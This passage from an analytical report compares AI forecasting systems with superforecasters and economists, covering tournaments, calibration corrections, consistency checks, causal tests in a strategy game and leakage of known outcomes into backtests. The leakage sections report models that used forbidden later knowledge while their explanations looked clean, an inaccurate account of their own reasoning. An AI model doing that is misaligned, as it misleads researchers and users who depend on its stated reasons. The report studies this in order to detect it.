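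The spring results also differ by type of question. Metaculus reports that the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numeric questions. The numeric score is encouraging for a survey about GDP growth, where most answers are numbers, but it is based on fewer than 30 questions.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that steadily improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone that year and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. Experiments in the original superforecasting research found that teams beat individuals. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*,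 the superforecasters also had to answer many questions in little time, with about eight people answering each one. The company uses at least 16 for a basic commission.

Good Judgment also points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series, and objects that some models copy market prices they can see. The questions resolved so far lean toward short horizons and are all yes-or-no, while the company's clients mostly want a distribution over several outcomes. Developers have also had time since 2024 to learn which data series the dataset questions use.

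Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who was surveyed about when AI would beat the benchmark and noted that, with new AI systems being tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. This is a serious concern because the benchmark has had more than 500 entries. It applies less to the July finding as a whole, because several systems from different developers were near the human score at once.

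The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded part of this. In its July announcement, it said that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. As of early December, it does not appear to have published results from that round. Good Judgment expects that if the new round keeps the old design, its human forecasts will only go out of date again.

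Both sides can be right, because AI systems can have caught up with superforecasters who answered alone and once, and still be behind a team of superforecasters with time to argue. Metaculus's tournaments help to show how much this difference matters, because they avoid several of the faults. Metaculus says its professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots could see none of this. The professionals still won by only a statistically insignificant margin. The bots had a small advantage because they answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days, when the most recent news was available. Metaculus's professionals are also not the same people as Good Judgment's. But the main objection to ForecastBench, that it handicapped the human side, doesn't explain a near tie here. When Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals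 had won every season by a large margin, Metaculus had not yet published either of the 2026 results.

Good Judgment's best evidence of a remaining human advantage is a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and according to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but when an event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 90% by only 0.01 on the Brier score. The Fed makes about eight rate decisions a year, so a test that starts in November 2024 can include at most about 14.

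Most of the people in this dispute have a financial interest in the outcome. Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters being worth their price. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them. That is a reason to give more weight to tournaments in which a third party chose the questions and scored the forecasts than to either side's account of its own client work.

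### Hedging, overconfidence and recalibration

A system could lose in the comparisons of overall accuracy so far because it is bad at telling events apart, like Ann, or because it hedges, like Cara. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by a team at the investment firm Bridgewater. It runs a language model ten times on each question, with a news search each time, and then combines the answers. The team found that the model hedged a good deal. Its forecasts tended to be too close to 50%, for instance 60% when 85% would have been right. Even for events that were certain, it often gave 95%, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. The team thinks the cause is probably the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

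The team corrected this with Platt scaling, a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%. In the version they used, it raises the odds to a fixed power:

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^α, with α = √3 ≈ 1.73

The correction leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged and moves 60% to 67%, 80% to 92% and 95% to 99.4%. It never changes the order of the forecasts, so it improves calibration without affecting discrimination.

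On 498 questions from the first ForecastBench round, the correction improved the AI system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 on the same questions, so the correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead. The team describes the final system as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, so neither lead means much. This was a backtest, so the outcomes were already known, although the team tried to keep them out of the search results.

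A study that sharpens its AI forecasts should do the same to its human medians, or show both sets uncorrected. A median of several people also tends to be too close to 50%, because each person has only part of the relevant information and hedges accordingly. Alur and colleagues found this in the superforecasters' median. When they applied the same formula to it, the best value of α was 1.72, almost exactly the value they had used for the AI system. The AI system kept its small lead.

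The correction depends on the model continuing to hedge. Alur and colleagues took their value of α from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to the test. When they estimated the correction from a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104, which suggests that the right amount of sharpening varies between question sets. Sharpening makes an overconfident model less accurate, and it also hurts a well-calibrated one. If 80% of the events a model puts at 80% happen, changing those forecasts to 92% worsens the score by about 0.014. Telling the Future lists occasional overconfidence among the remaining flaws of current AI forecasters. Like sharpening, the superforecaster persona in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment moved forecasts away from 50%, but it did not improve accuracy.

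### Calibration for ranges

In the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, each economist's low and high figures for GDP growth form an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that growth falls below it and a 10% chance that growth falls above it. A forecaster's intervals are well calibrated if they contain the outcome about 80% of the time, with the misses split evenly above and below.

A forecaster can capture 80% of outcomes with useless intervals by making four out of five enormous and the fifth absurdly narrow, so a good scoring rule counts width as well as misses. One standard rule for an 80% interval adds its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster predicts growth of 1% to 4% and another predicts 2% to 3%. If growth is 2.4%, the wide interval scores 3 and the narrow one scores 1. If growth is 4.2%, the wide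 interval scores 3 + 10 × 0.2 = 5 and the narrow one scores 1 + 10 × 1.2 = 13.

A single outcome is very little evidence about calibration, and the American economy has had only 15 separate five-year periods since 1950. On average, a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals would contain 12 of the 15 outcomes, and an overconfident forecaster's intervals with a 65% hit rate would contain about 10. Luck could easily hide that difference. Asking about employment and wages in the same years adds less evidence than it seems to, because one recession would affect all these outcomes. So the best evidence on whether AI ranges can be trusted comes from a field that produces many separate results in a short time.

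### Forecasting the results of economic experiments

Economists often publicly register the plan of an experiment before they run it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, November 2026) used these plans to test whether language models could predict the results. The models received the plan and, without web access, predicted the size of the treatment effect with an 80% interval. A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes, such as how much a cash payment raises school enrollment. Vivalt tested each model only on papers that first appeared after its knowledge cutoff. After checks that each question matched a published result, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

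The effects are in standard deviations, which makes results about income comparable with results about test scores. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, could be tested on 862 questions from 21 papers published since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. The table shows the average squared error on these papers for all the models and for two simple rules.

| Forecaster | Average squared error |
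| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 0.0226 each |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Predicting the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| Predicting no effect | 0.0400 |

Some of the error is unavoidable because an experiment with a limited number of participants measures the true effect imprecisely. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error fell to 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for predicting the average.

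The 80% intervals were also well calibrated for five of the six models, containing the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is statistically compatible with 80%. The intervals from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, were too narrow and contained the result only 65.3% of the time. Errors were generally larger where intervals were wider, so the widths gave some indication of which results would be hard to predict. Of all the evidence on AI forecasts, this is the most similar to a survey of economists, since the questions are about economics and the answers are numbers with ranges.

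Still, Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with economists, so the study doesn't show whether economists would have done better. The questions were also heavily screened, and studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict. Some results may have leaked to the models, although they still beat the average-effect rule when Vivalt removed the papers they had predicted best. Most of the experiments compared participants who received a treatment with others who did not. Such experiments can't measure what happens when the whole economy adopts a new technology and wages, prices and investment all adjust.

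### From next month to 2050

Nearly all the evidence above comes from questions that resolved within months, and none comes from horizons longer than about two years. It is unclear how well this evidence applies to the survey's questions about 2030 and 2050.

Waiting for long-run results is of limited help in judging AI forecasters, because developers replace models before their long-run forecasts can be scored. ForecastBench collects forecasts for up to ten years ahead. The three-year forecasts from its first round come due in July 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2034, but the models that made them were already obsolete in 2026. A system that enters today will get its first three-year results in late 2029, and by then its developers will almost certainly have replaced the models inside it. An economist who turns out to be right about 2030, by contrast, will probably still be around to ask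 about 2035.

Astral Codex Ten's ideal experiment for testing long-range forecasts would be to ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast years that have already happened. A model that had read nothing written after 1990 could forecast growth in 2015, and researchers could check the answer immediately. But the model would have much less text to learn from than a current one, and researchers could still check its forecasts against only one course of history. The blog identifies only one study of 25-year forecasts, which covers only human forecasters.

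Evidence about people suggests that skill on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. The study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters kept their advantage over ordinary forecasters up to 300 days ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics, to forecast long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, about three years later, and found that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. If superforecasters have no clear advantage over experts at that range, then matching superforecasters on short-range questions does not show that an AI system would beat economists on questions about 2030.

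There is also reason to expect short-run methods to fail over the long run. Most things don't change much in three months, and Metaculus's published prompt for its own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is excellent advice for a question that resolves in a few months, but forecasts for 2050 depend on whether the world will keep changing slowly, which is in dispute. A forecaster who expects growth to stay near 2.5% and one who expects AI to double it could have identical records on questions about next quarter. Short tournaments therefore reward the habit of favoring the status quo without testing whether it is right for 2050. This applies equally to superforecasters, who relied mainly on historical growth trends in the survey. The same habit has so far led both people and AI systems to underestimate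 AI progress.

Finding the right data, working out historical frequencies, doing the arithmetic correctly and not overreacting to the news should help at any horizon, but more for 2030 than for 2050. The survey's growth figure for 2030 is an average over five years, the first of which is nearly over, so someone who reads current statistics well already knows about a fifth of the answer. Researchers can also score forecasts for 2027 and 2028 to see who is on course. The figure for 2050 is an average over years that are two decades off. Conditional forecasts, such as growth if AI progress is rapid, may never be scored, because the condition may not be met.

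Calibration may not carry over to long-range questions either. At long range even an excellent forecaster discriminates less, so well-calibrated probabilities should move toward the base rate and ranges should widen. A correction tuned on short-range questions pushes the other way. If a model says 70% on a set of long-range questions and 60% of those events happen, its miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Platt scaling with α = 1.73 would turn the 70% into 81% and raise the miscalibration to about 0.045. The hedging that lowers a model's score in a tournament might be about right for questions about 2050. Likewise, the good coverage in Vivalt's study shows that models can estimate roughly how much the results of experiments vary, but it doesn't show that they can estimate how much an economy can change in 25 years.

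Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, although capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this rigorously. His view runs against his employer's commercial interest, but it is still only an opinion. The record up to late 2026 justifies treating good AI systems as roughly equal to top human forecasters on questions about the coming year. For 2030, it justifies taking their forecasts seriously without ranking them above those of economists. For 2050, it gives almost no reason to rank the AI group's median above or below any other group's. Readers who want to choose between the 2050 forecasts have to assess the arguments and whether each forecaster's range is wide enough for a date so far away.

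## Consistency across related questions and repeated asking

Researchers can't score forecasts for 2050 yet, but they can already check whether a forecaster's predictions contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that labor force participation will be below 55% in 2050 and a 40% chance that it will be below 50%. Any rate below 50% is also below 55%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed looking for such contradictions when nobody can tell whether an AI system's answers are correct.

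Researchers can test three properties without knowing any outcomes:

- Logical consistency is the agreement of a forecaster's answers to related questions with the rules of probability.
- Stability is getting nearly the same answer when the same question is repeated or reworded, with the same information available.
- Agreement between rationale and number means that the written reasons support the figure given with them.

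Consistency and stability don't make a forecaster accurate. A program that predicted 1% growth for every year and every scenario would be perfectly consistent and stable. But if a forecaster's answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong.

### The main rules

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% for a recession, 60% for no recession |
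| Exhaustive scenarios | P(slow) + P(moderate) + P(rapid) = 1 | 45%, 45% and 20% |
| Deadlines | P(A by 2030) ≤ P(A by 2050) | 30% by 2030, 25% by 2050 |
| Joint probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 20% for A, 50% for B given A, 15% for both |

The deadline rule applies only to events that happen by a date. Unemployment could well be more likely to exceed 10% in 2030 than in 2050.

Together, the rules require a forecaster's unconditional mean to equal the average of their conditional means, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, and expects mean growth of 2.0%, 2.5% and 3.5% in them. Their unconditional mean must then be about 2.45%, so a forecast of 3% would contradict their other answers.

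Medians need not obey this rule. If growth has a 60% chance of being 2% and a 40% chance of being 7%, the mean is 4% but the median is 2%. Karger and colleagues asked for medians, so their forecasts need not follow the rule, but some checks still work. The unconditional median must lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians. And if someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and forecasts median growth of 8% in that scenario, growth has at least a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance of reaching 8%. Their unconditional high figure, which growth should have only a 10% chance of exceeding, therefore can't be below 8%.

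The rules also apply to each forecaster's answers, not to group medians. Three people who give the scenarios 70%/20%/10%, 20%/70%/10% and 10%/10%/80% are all consistent, but the medians of their answers are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 50%.

### How to score a contradiction

No forecaster's probabilities are perfectly consistent, so a useful test has to measure how large a contradiction is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured this by how much money a trader could make from it. They treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell both bets for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents.

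Their actual measure uses a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For an event with probability *p* and its negation with probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is:

*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This measure is zero when the two probabilities, *p* and *q*, add up to 1. For answers of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score about 0.057 because an error of a few points matters more near certainty. A second measure estimates how far the answers are from what random variation in a consistent forecaster could explain.

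The team tested models from 2024 against ten consistency rules. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 41% of the joint probability checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks, in which two wordings of a question should get the same answer. These models are long out of date, so for questions about 2050 the failure rates matter less than another part of the study, which examined whether consistent forecasters were more accurate.

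More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate, though this depended on the rule. For joint probability, the correlation between the profit measure of inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the less consistent forecasters were if anything more accurate. One likely reason is that a forecaster can easily satisfy the negation rule without any knowledge of the subject. A model that always answers 50% passes it, but fails on joint probability because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

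Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations therefore don't show that a consistent model will be right about 2050. The team released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will eventually show whether the relationship holds over several years.

### Whether enforcing consistency improves accuracy

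Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation. Changing both to 50% lowers the total squared error from 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, whatever happens. But if the event happens, the squared error of the forecast for the event rises from 0.16 to 0.25. With larger groups of questions, too, moving the answers to the nearest consistent set of probabilities never raises their total squared error, but it can make the one answer that matters less accurate.

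Paleka and colleagues built a program that wrote related questions, asked GPT-4o mini to answer them, and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. For each question from ForecastBench, they generated its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 then answered every question separately, with web search. Its answers contradicted one another badly. Probabilities that should have summed to 100% typically missed by about 22 percentage points for an event and its negation, and by about 47 points for a set of alternatives (root mean square).

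A smaller model then took all the answers and reasons for a group of related questions as input and revised the probabilities. The team had trained it on questions with known outcomes to achieve a low Brier score, few contradictions and small changes to the original forecasts. When probabilities should have summed to 1, the penalty for contradictions was the squared gap between their sum and 1. In a chain, where no probability should exceed the next, it was the amount by which one did.

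On 1,587 later questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares the method with several alternatives. Negative numbers are improvements on the original forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Sums that should equal 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
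| Trained without the written reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest changes that satisfy the rules | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its own answers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Enforcing consistency did little for accuracy by itself. Making the smallest changes needed to remove every contradiction improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, and when GPT-5.1 reconciled its own answers, they became perfectly consistent but less accurate. Dropping the penalty for contradictions left accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the gain disappeared when the model was not shown the reasons for the answers, which suggests that the gain came from weighing the evidence behind conflicting answers.

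The last row also shows why a survey's format matters. A model that sees all the related questions and the rules together can easily make its numbers fit, so consistency is better evidence of a coherent view when the model has answered each question in a separate conversation.

### Repeating and rewording a question

Averaging ten runs removes about 90% of any random error and none of the error that is the same every time, so it can be used to estimate how much of the inconsistency is random. Averaging reduced the squared error by 76% for negation but by only 21% for sets of alternatives. So roughly 85% of the negation error was random, compared with just under a quarter of the error for sets of alternatives. If researchers asked a model for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress in three separate conversations, the total might be far from 100% however often they repeated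 the questions. Asking for all three at once avoids this problem but hides the underlying inconsistency.

A model that gives the same answer every time can still be unstable. At a temperature of zero, it may repeat a number almost exactly but change it when someone rewords the question. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of a single coherent view. On this account, one judges an answer's credibility by checking whether the model still gives it in different contexts.

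As with personas, a new wording has an effect only if it changes the answers more than repeating the same question does. Some of o1-mini's failures on paraphrases were probably random variation. Researchers should ask each wording several times, over a short period and with the same search results, so that changes in the news aren't mistaken for instability.

### Whether the reasons match the number

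A forecaster might write that AI will add two percentage points to a normal growth rate of 2%, and then forecast 2.5%. A study could count the stated reason and include the forecast in its median without anyone noticing that the two conflict. A simple check is to remove the forecast from the rationale, ask a reader who hasn't seen it what forecast the reasons support, and compare the two forecasts.

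Agreement doesn't show that the reasons are sound. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five models forecast events in a strategy game and predict the intermediate steps, which could be checked against the game's records. In 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, depending on the model and the format, the final answer beat a simple extrapolation of the trend but the intermediate predictions did not. In these cases, the models reached good answers through a poor account of how the game would develop. Such rationales would mislead a study that polls AI models as a fourth reasoning style, even though the forecasts were good.

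### Conditional and causal questions

Consistent conditional forecasts can still be wrong, so researchers also need to compare them with outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that earlier models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which is one reason to doubt these forecasts. One AI system in the Bright Line Watch survey also failed to take a stated condition into account.

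Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for causal ones. A conditional forecast describes the worlds in which the condition comes true, including whatever made it come true, while a causal forecast describes what would change if someone brought the condition about and left everything before it alone. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example in which Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage at 62% if the US legislated a pause in training advanced models by the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. The model's explanation attributed the difference to the events that would lead to a pause, not to the pause itself. It gave the legislation only a 1.5% chance, on the grounds that Congress would pass it only after some great shock, which would probably also cause damage.

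These answers would pass any consistency check, because they imply a coherent overall probability of 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8% ≈ 8.8%. The questions about growth under rapid AI progress can be misread in the same way. A strong economy could pay for more data centers and speed up AI progress, so the gap between a forecaster's growth figures for the slow and rapid scenarios may not be the effect they expect AI to have.

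FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its forecasting system to imagine advising someone who will soon make the decision. The company supports this with evidence that the resulting reasoning looks right, not that the forecasts proved accurate. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten suggested combining many conditional forecasts so that the two cases being compared differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for people but manageable for a model. The method works only if these facts include the important common causes.

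No one can observe what would have happened if real events had gone differently, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), researchers copy a saved game at turn 60, change one thing, such as a civilization's government, and let the computer play on. They can then score three kinds of forecast: P(Y), the ordinary probability of an outcome Y; P(Y | X), its probability in games where X happens naturally; and P(Y | do(X)), its probability when the researchers impose X.

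In two pilots, Lee and colleagues switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Forecasts from all nine models were closer to the outcome on average when the models were told of the change. In a check with Claude Opus 4.5, an empty condition barely affected the Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169 without any condition), but the switch to a republic worsened it to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not merely to the word "if". That seems right, but it doesn't show that the response was a good one. They call the pilots demonstrations and suggest a further test in which a model forecasts the same outcome under several conditions, to see whether the answers obey the rules of probability.

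Li and colleagues have since run a larger test in the same game, with 475 simulated worlds and eleven models. They measured how well each model predicted the size of an effect:

Score = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effect|)

On effect size, a perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all eleven scored below 0 on size. Claude Opus 5 did best, at −0.08, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. With tools and a manual on how the game works, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.13, against an estimated maximum of 0.39, so ignorance of the game explains part of the failure. Models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not reliably good at predicting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at forecasting quantities such as a civilization's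 wealth, but was among the weaker ones at predicting the direction of effects.

The models also changed their forecasts about as much after irrelevant changes to the game as after real ones. Li and colleagues call this over-reaction. Some of it may be random variation, because they calculated each predicted effect by subtracting one answer from another, and even two answers to the same question would differ somewhat. Either way, a study of economic scenarios could have the same problem. If a model forecasts 8% growth under rapid AI progress where economists forecast 3.5%, its forecast may reflect something they missed, or the model may react too strongly to conditions. Asking it to forecast growth under an irrelevant condition would show how much its answers change when they shouldn't.

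These results contrast with Vivalt's finding that models predicted the effects of economic experiments much better than always predicting no effect would. The models in that study forecast effects directly and had probably been trained on reports of many similar experiments. Growth under rapid AI progress is more like the game in that it has few precedents and depends on many people reacting to one another. But Freeciv is far simpler than an economy, and Li and colleagues did not test the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

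It is unclear whether people would do better. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, ten members of the public answered ordinary questions about two Freeciv worlds, and their average forecast was no more accurate than giving every possible answer equal probability. They did not answer the questions about interventions.

### What a study loses by discarding incoherent people

People also contradict themselves. Karger and colleagues checked whether each respondent's scenario probabilities summed to 100% and whether the conditional forecasts were compatible with the unconditional one. They invited respondents to revise flagged answers. When someone didn't, the team removed the forecasts that failed certain checks and kept those that failed others. These revisions and removals changed the group results only slightly.

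Even when discarding incoherent answers has little effect on the median, it favors people who are comfortable with probabilities, and they may hold different views about the economy from those who are not. This matters most for the general public, whom the study includes because they are not experts. The growth results include 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The coherence checks may not explain all of that gap, but after losing a third of its members, the public sample may no longer represent the same population.

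An incoherent answer can still be informative. Someone whose scenario probabilities add up to 110% has shown which scenario they think is most likely. Someone who forecasts higher growth in every scenario than they do overall may have misunderstood the question, or thought seriously about AI only when the scenarios prompted them to. Their written reasons could show which explanation is right, but only if the study keeps them.

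Removing contradictions from only the people's answers or only the models' would also distort a comparison between them. The people in the survey could see how the questions were related, and some got a chance to revise their answers. A model that answers each question in a separate conversation has neither advantage, so it may look less coherent than people for reasons that have little to do with its beliefs. A fair comparison would give people and models the same opportunity to revise, and would report their answers from before and after revision.

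## Contamination by known outcomes and by other people's forecasts

A model can do well on a test because it had access to the answers, and it can agree with economists because it had access to their forecasts. Neither would be evidence of good judgment. Outcome leakage occurs when a model can get the answer it is supposed to predict from its training data or a search. Leakage can't affect a forecast for 2050, since nobody knows the answer yet, but it can inflate the track record that persuades people to take such a forecast seriously. Exposure occurs when a forecaster has seen the forecasts its own will be compared with, and it can affect forecasts for any date. Models can also influence economists and superforecasters who consult a chatbot before they answer.

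### Recall that looks like skill

A backtest uses events with known outcomes, so it gives a result immediately. But nearly all of economic history predates a language model's knowledge cutoff, so the model's training data may include those outcomes.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could recall past American unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and, on some dates, the exact level of the stock market. They also asked it whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, which happens about half the time, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference, and 98% is far too accurate for genuine forecasting. For quarters after its real cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time,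 but this result can cover only about eight quarters, too few to show that the model is worse than a coin toss.

A prompt can't solve this problem because it changes only the question, while the model stays the same. To learn how a model would have forecast in 2007, researchers need an answer from a model with parameters θ₂₀₀₇, the numbers that training would have produced from text written up to 2007. Instead, they get an answer from a model with parameters θ, which come from all the training text up to its cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. The first model might rate it as optimistic, and the second, which also learned about the 2008 crash, might rate it as negative.

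Researchers have proved that when a model has seen the outcomes, nobody can tell from its accuracy whether it predicted them or recalled them. Low accuracy after a model is told to forget the outcomes is no more informative, because the model might only be imitating a worse forecaster. Hiding names and dates often fails to prevent recall. Researchers masked every name, number, place and date in the transcript of a company's call with investors, and GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. Researchers can also ask a model directly for the figures they plan to test it on. If it knows them, the backtest is worthless, but a failure to produce them doesn't rule out recall, because another prompt might still elicit them.

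In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can ignore what they know when told to. They gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, some resolved before all the models' cutoffs and the rest after all of them, and told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. A model that followed this instruction should do about equally well on both sets. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked much better for business questions, where it closed 91%, than for politics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because the training data contain so much about elections.

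The later questions might have been harder, so the team also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of that year, scored better, at 0.136, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions from after both cutoffs. Comparing models with different cutoffs is a good test for leakage. It can't show whether the model with the later cutoff was trained on the outcomes or only on more of the news leading up to them, but either would give it an unfair advantage.

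Reading a model's explanations is a poor way to detect leakage. When instructed to forget, models trained for step-by-step reasoning made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their explanations. These models still had a larger unexplained gap than the others, 0.097 compared with 0.067.

### Fake date tests

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduces a check that doesn't require estimating how accurate the model should be. A model receives two nearly identical prompts. The first states that today is May 15, 2005, and that the Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, growth 3.6% and inflation 3.5%. It asks for the interest rate a year later and rules out using any knowledge of the world after May 15, 2002, apart from these figures. The second contains the same figures and the same 2002 limit, but gives today's date as February 15, 2030.

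A model that obeys the limit has the same information in both cases, so its two sets of forecasts should have the same distribution. If they differ, the model has probably responded to the real date by using knowledge that the prompt ruled out. The limit falls three years before the stated date so that the model can't use economic news from around the stated date without breaking the limit.

The test covered three open models from 2025: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. Eliseev and Seleznev used 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and asked for interest rates, inflation and GDP growth. They ran each prompt 100 times, which makes 48,000 forecasts per model. For each date they measured the largest gap between the two distributions:

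*D* = max |*F*(*x*) with the real date − *F*(*x*) with the fake date|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of forecasts at or below *x*. They then shuffled the labels "real" and "fake" 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a gap as large. All three models failed this test for all three quantities. Even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates at once, no p-value was above 0.008.

The gaps were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, the available figures showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. The models mostly treated these as signs of a recession when given the real date, but when the date was changed to 2030, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation and forecast higher values for all three. Kimi-K2 often referred openly to events after its 2005 limit, such as stress in the financial system.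 DeepSeek's explanations usually looked legitimate and became suspicious only when compared with those it gave for the 2030 date.

Economists in November 2008 also knew about the financial crisis, so a model that mentions it has broken the instruction but hasn't necessarily used the outcome. A second version of the test, like most backtests, lets the model use information up to the stated date. A failure can then come from leakage or from what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model has learned from years of writing about the economy of 2008 but may know almost nothing about the current quarter. It may therefore forecast less well today than in the backtest, even if no outcome leaked. All three models failed this version too, and in at least one case the leak was explicit. When asked to forecast inflation a year ahead as if it were August 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices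 in late 2008 and early 2009.

A contaminated backtest could still pass this test, because the same leaked knowledge could enter both forecasts or a model could recognize 2008 from the figures alone. A model could also fail without any leaked knowledge if it forecasts differently for 2030 merely because of the date. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by varying the fake date up to 2035. Changing the fake date mostly affected the forecasts much less than switching between real and fake dates did, though for some of Qwen3's forecasts the two effects were similar in size. Eliseev and Seleznev did not test reasoning models, but Li and Wang's results give little reason to expect those to do better.

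*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent predictive power depends on memorization. Studies such as Hansen and colleagues' simulation of professional forecasters need a check like this before anyone counts the models' accuracy as skill.

### Leaks through search and the choice of questions

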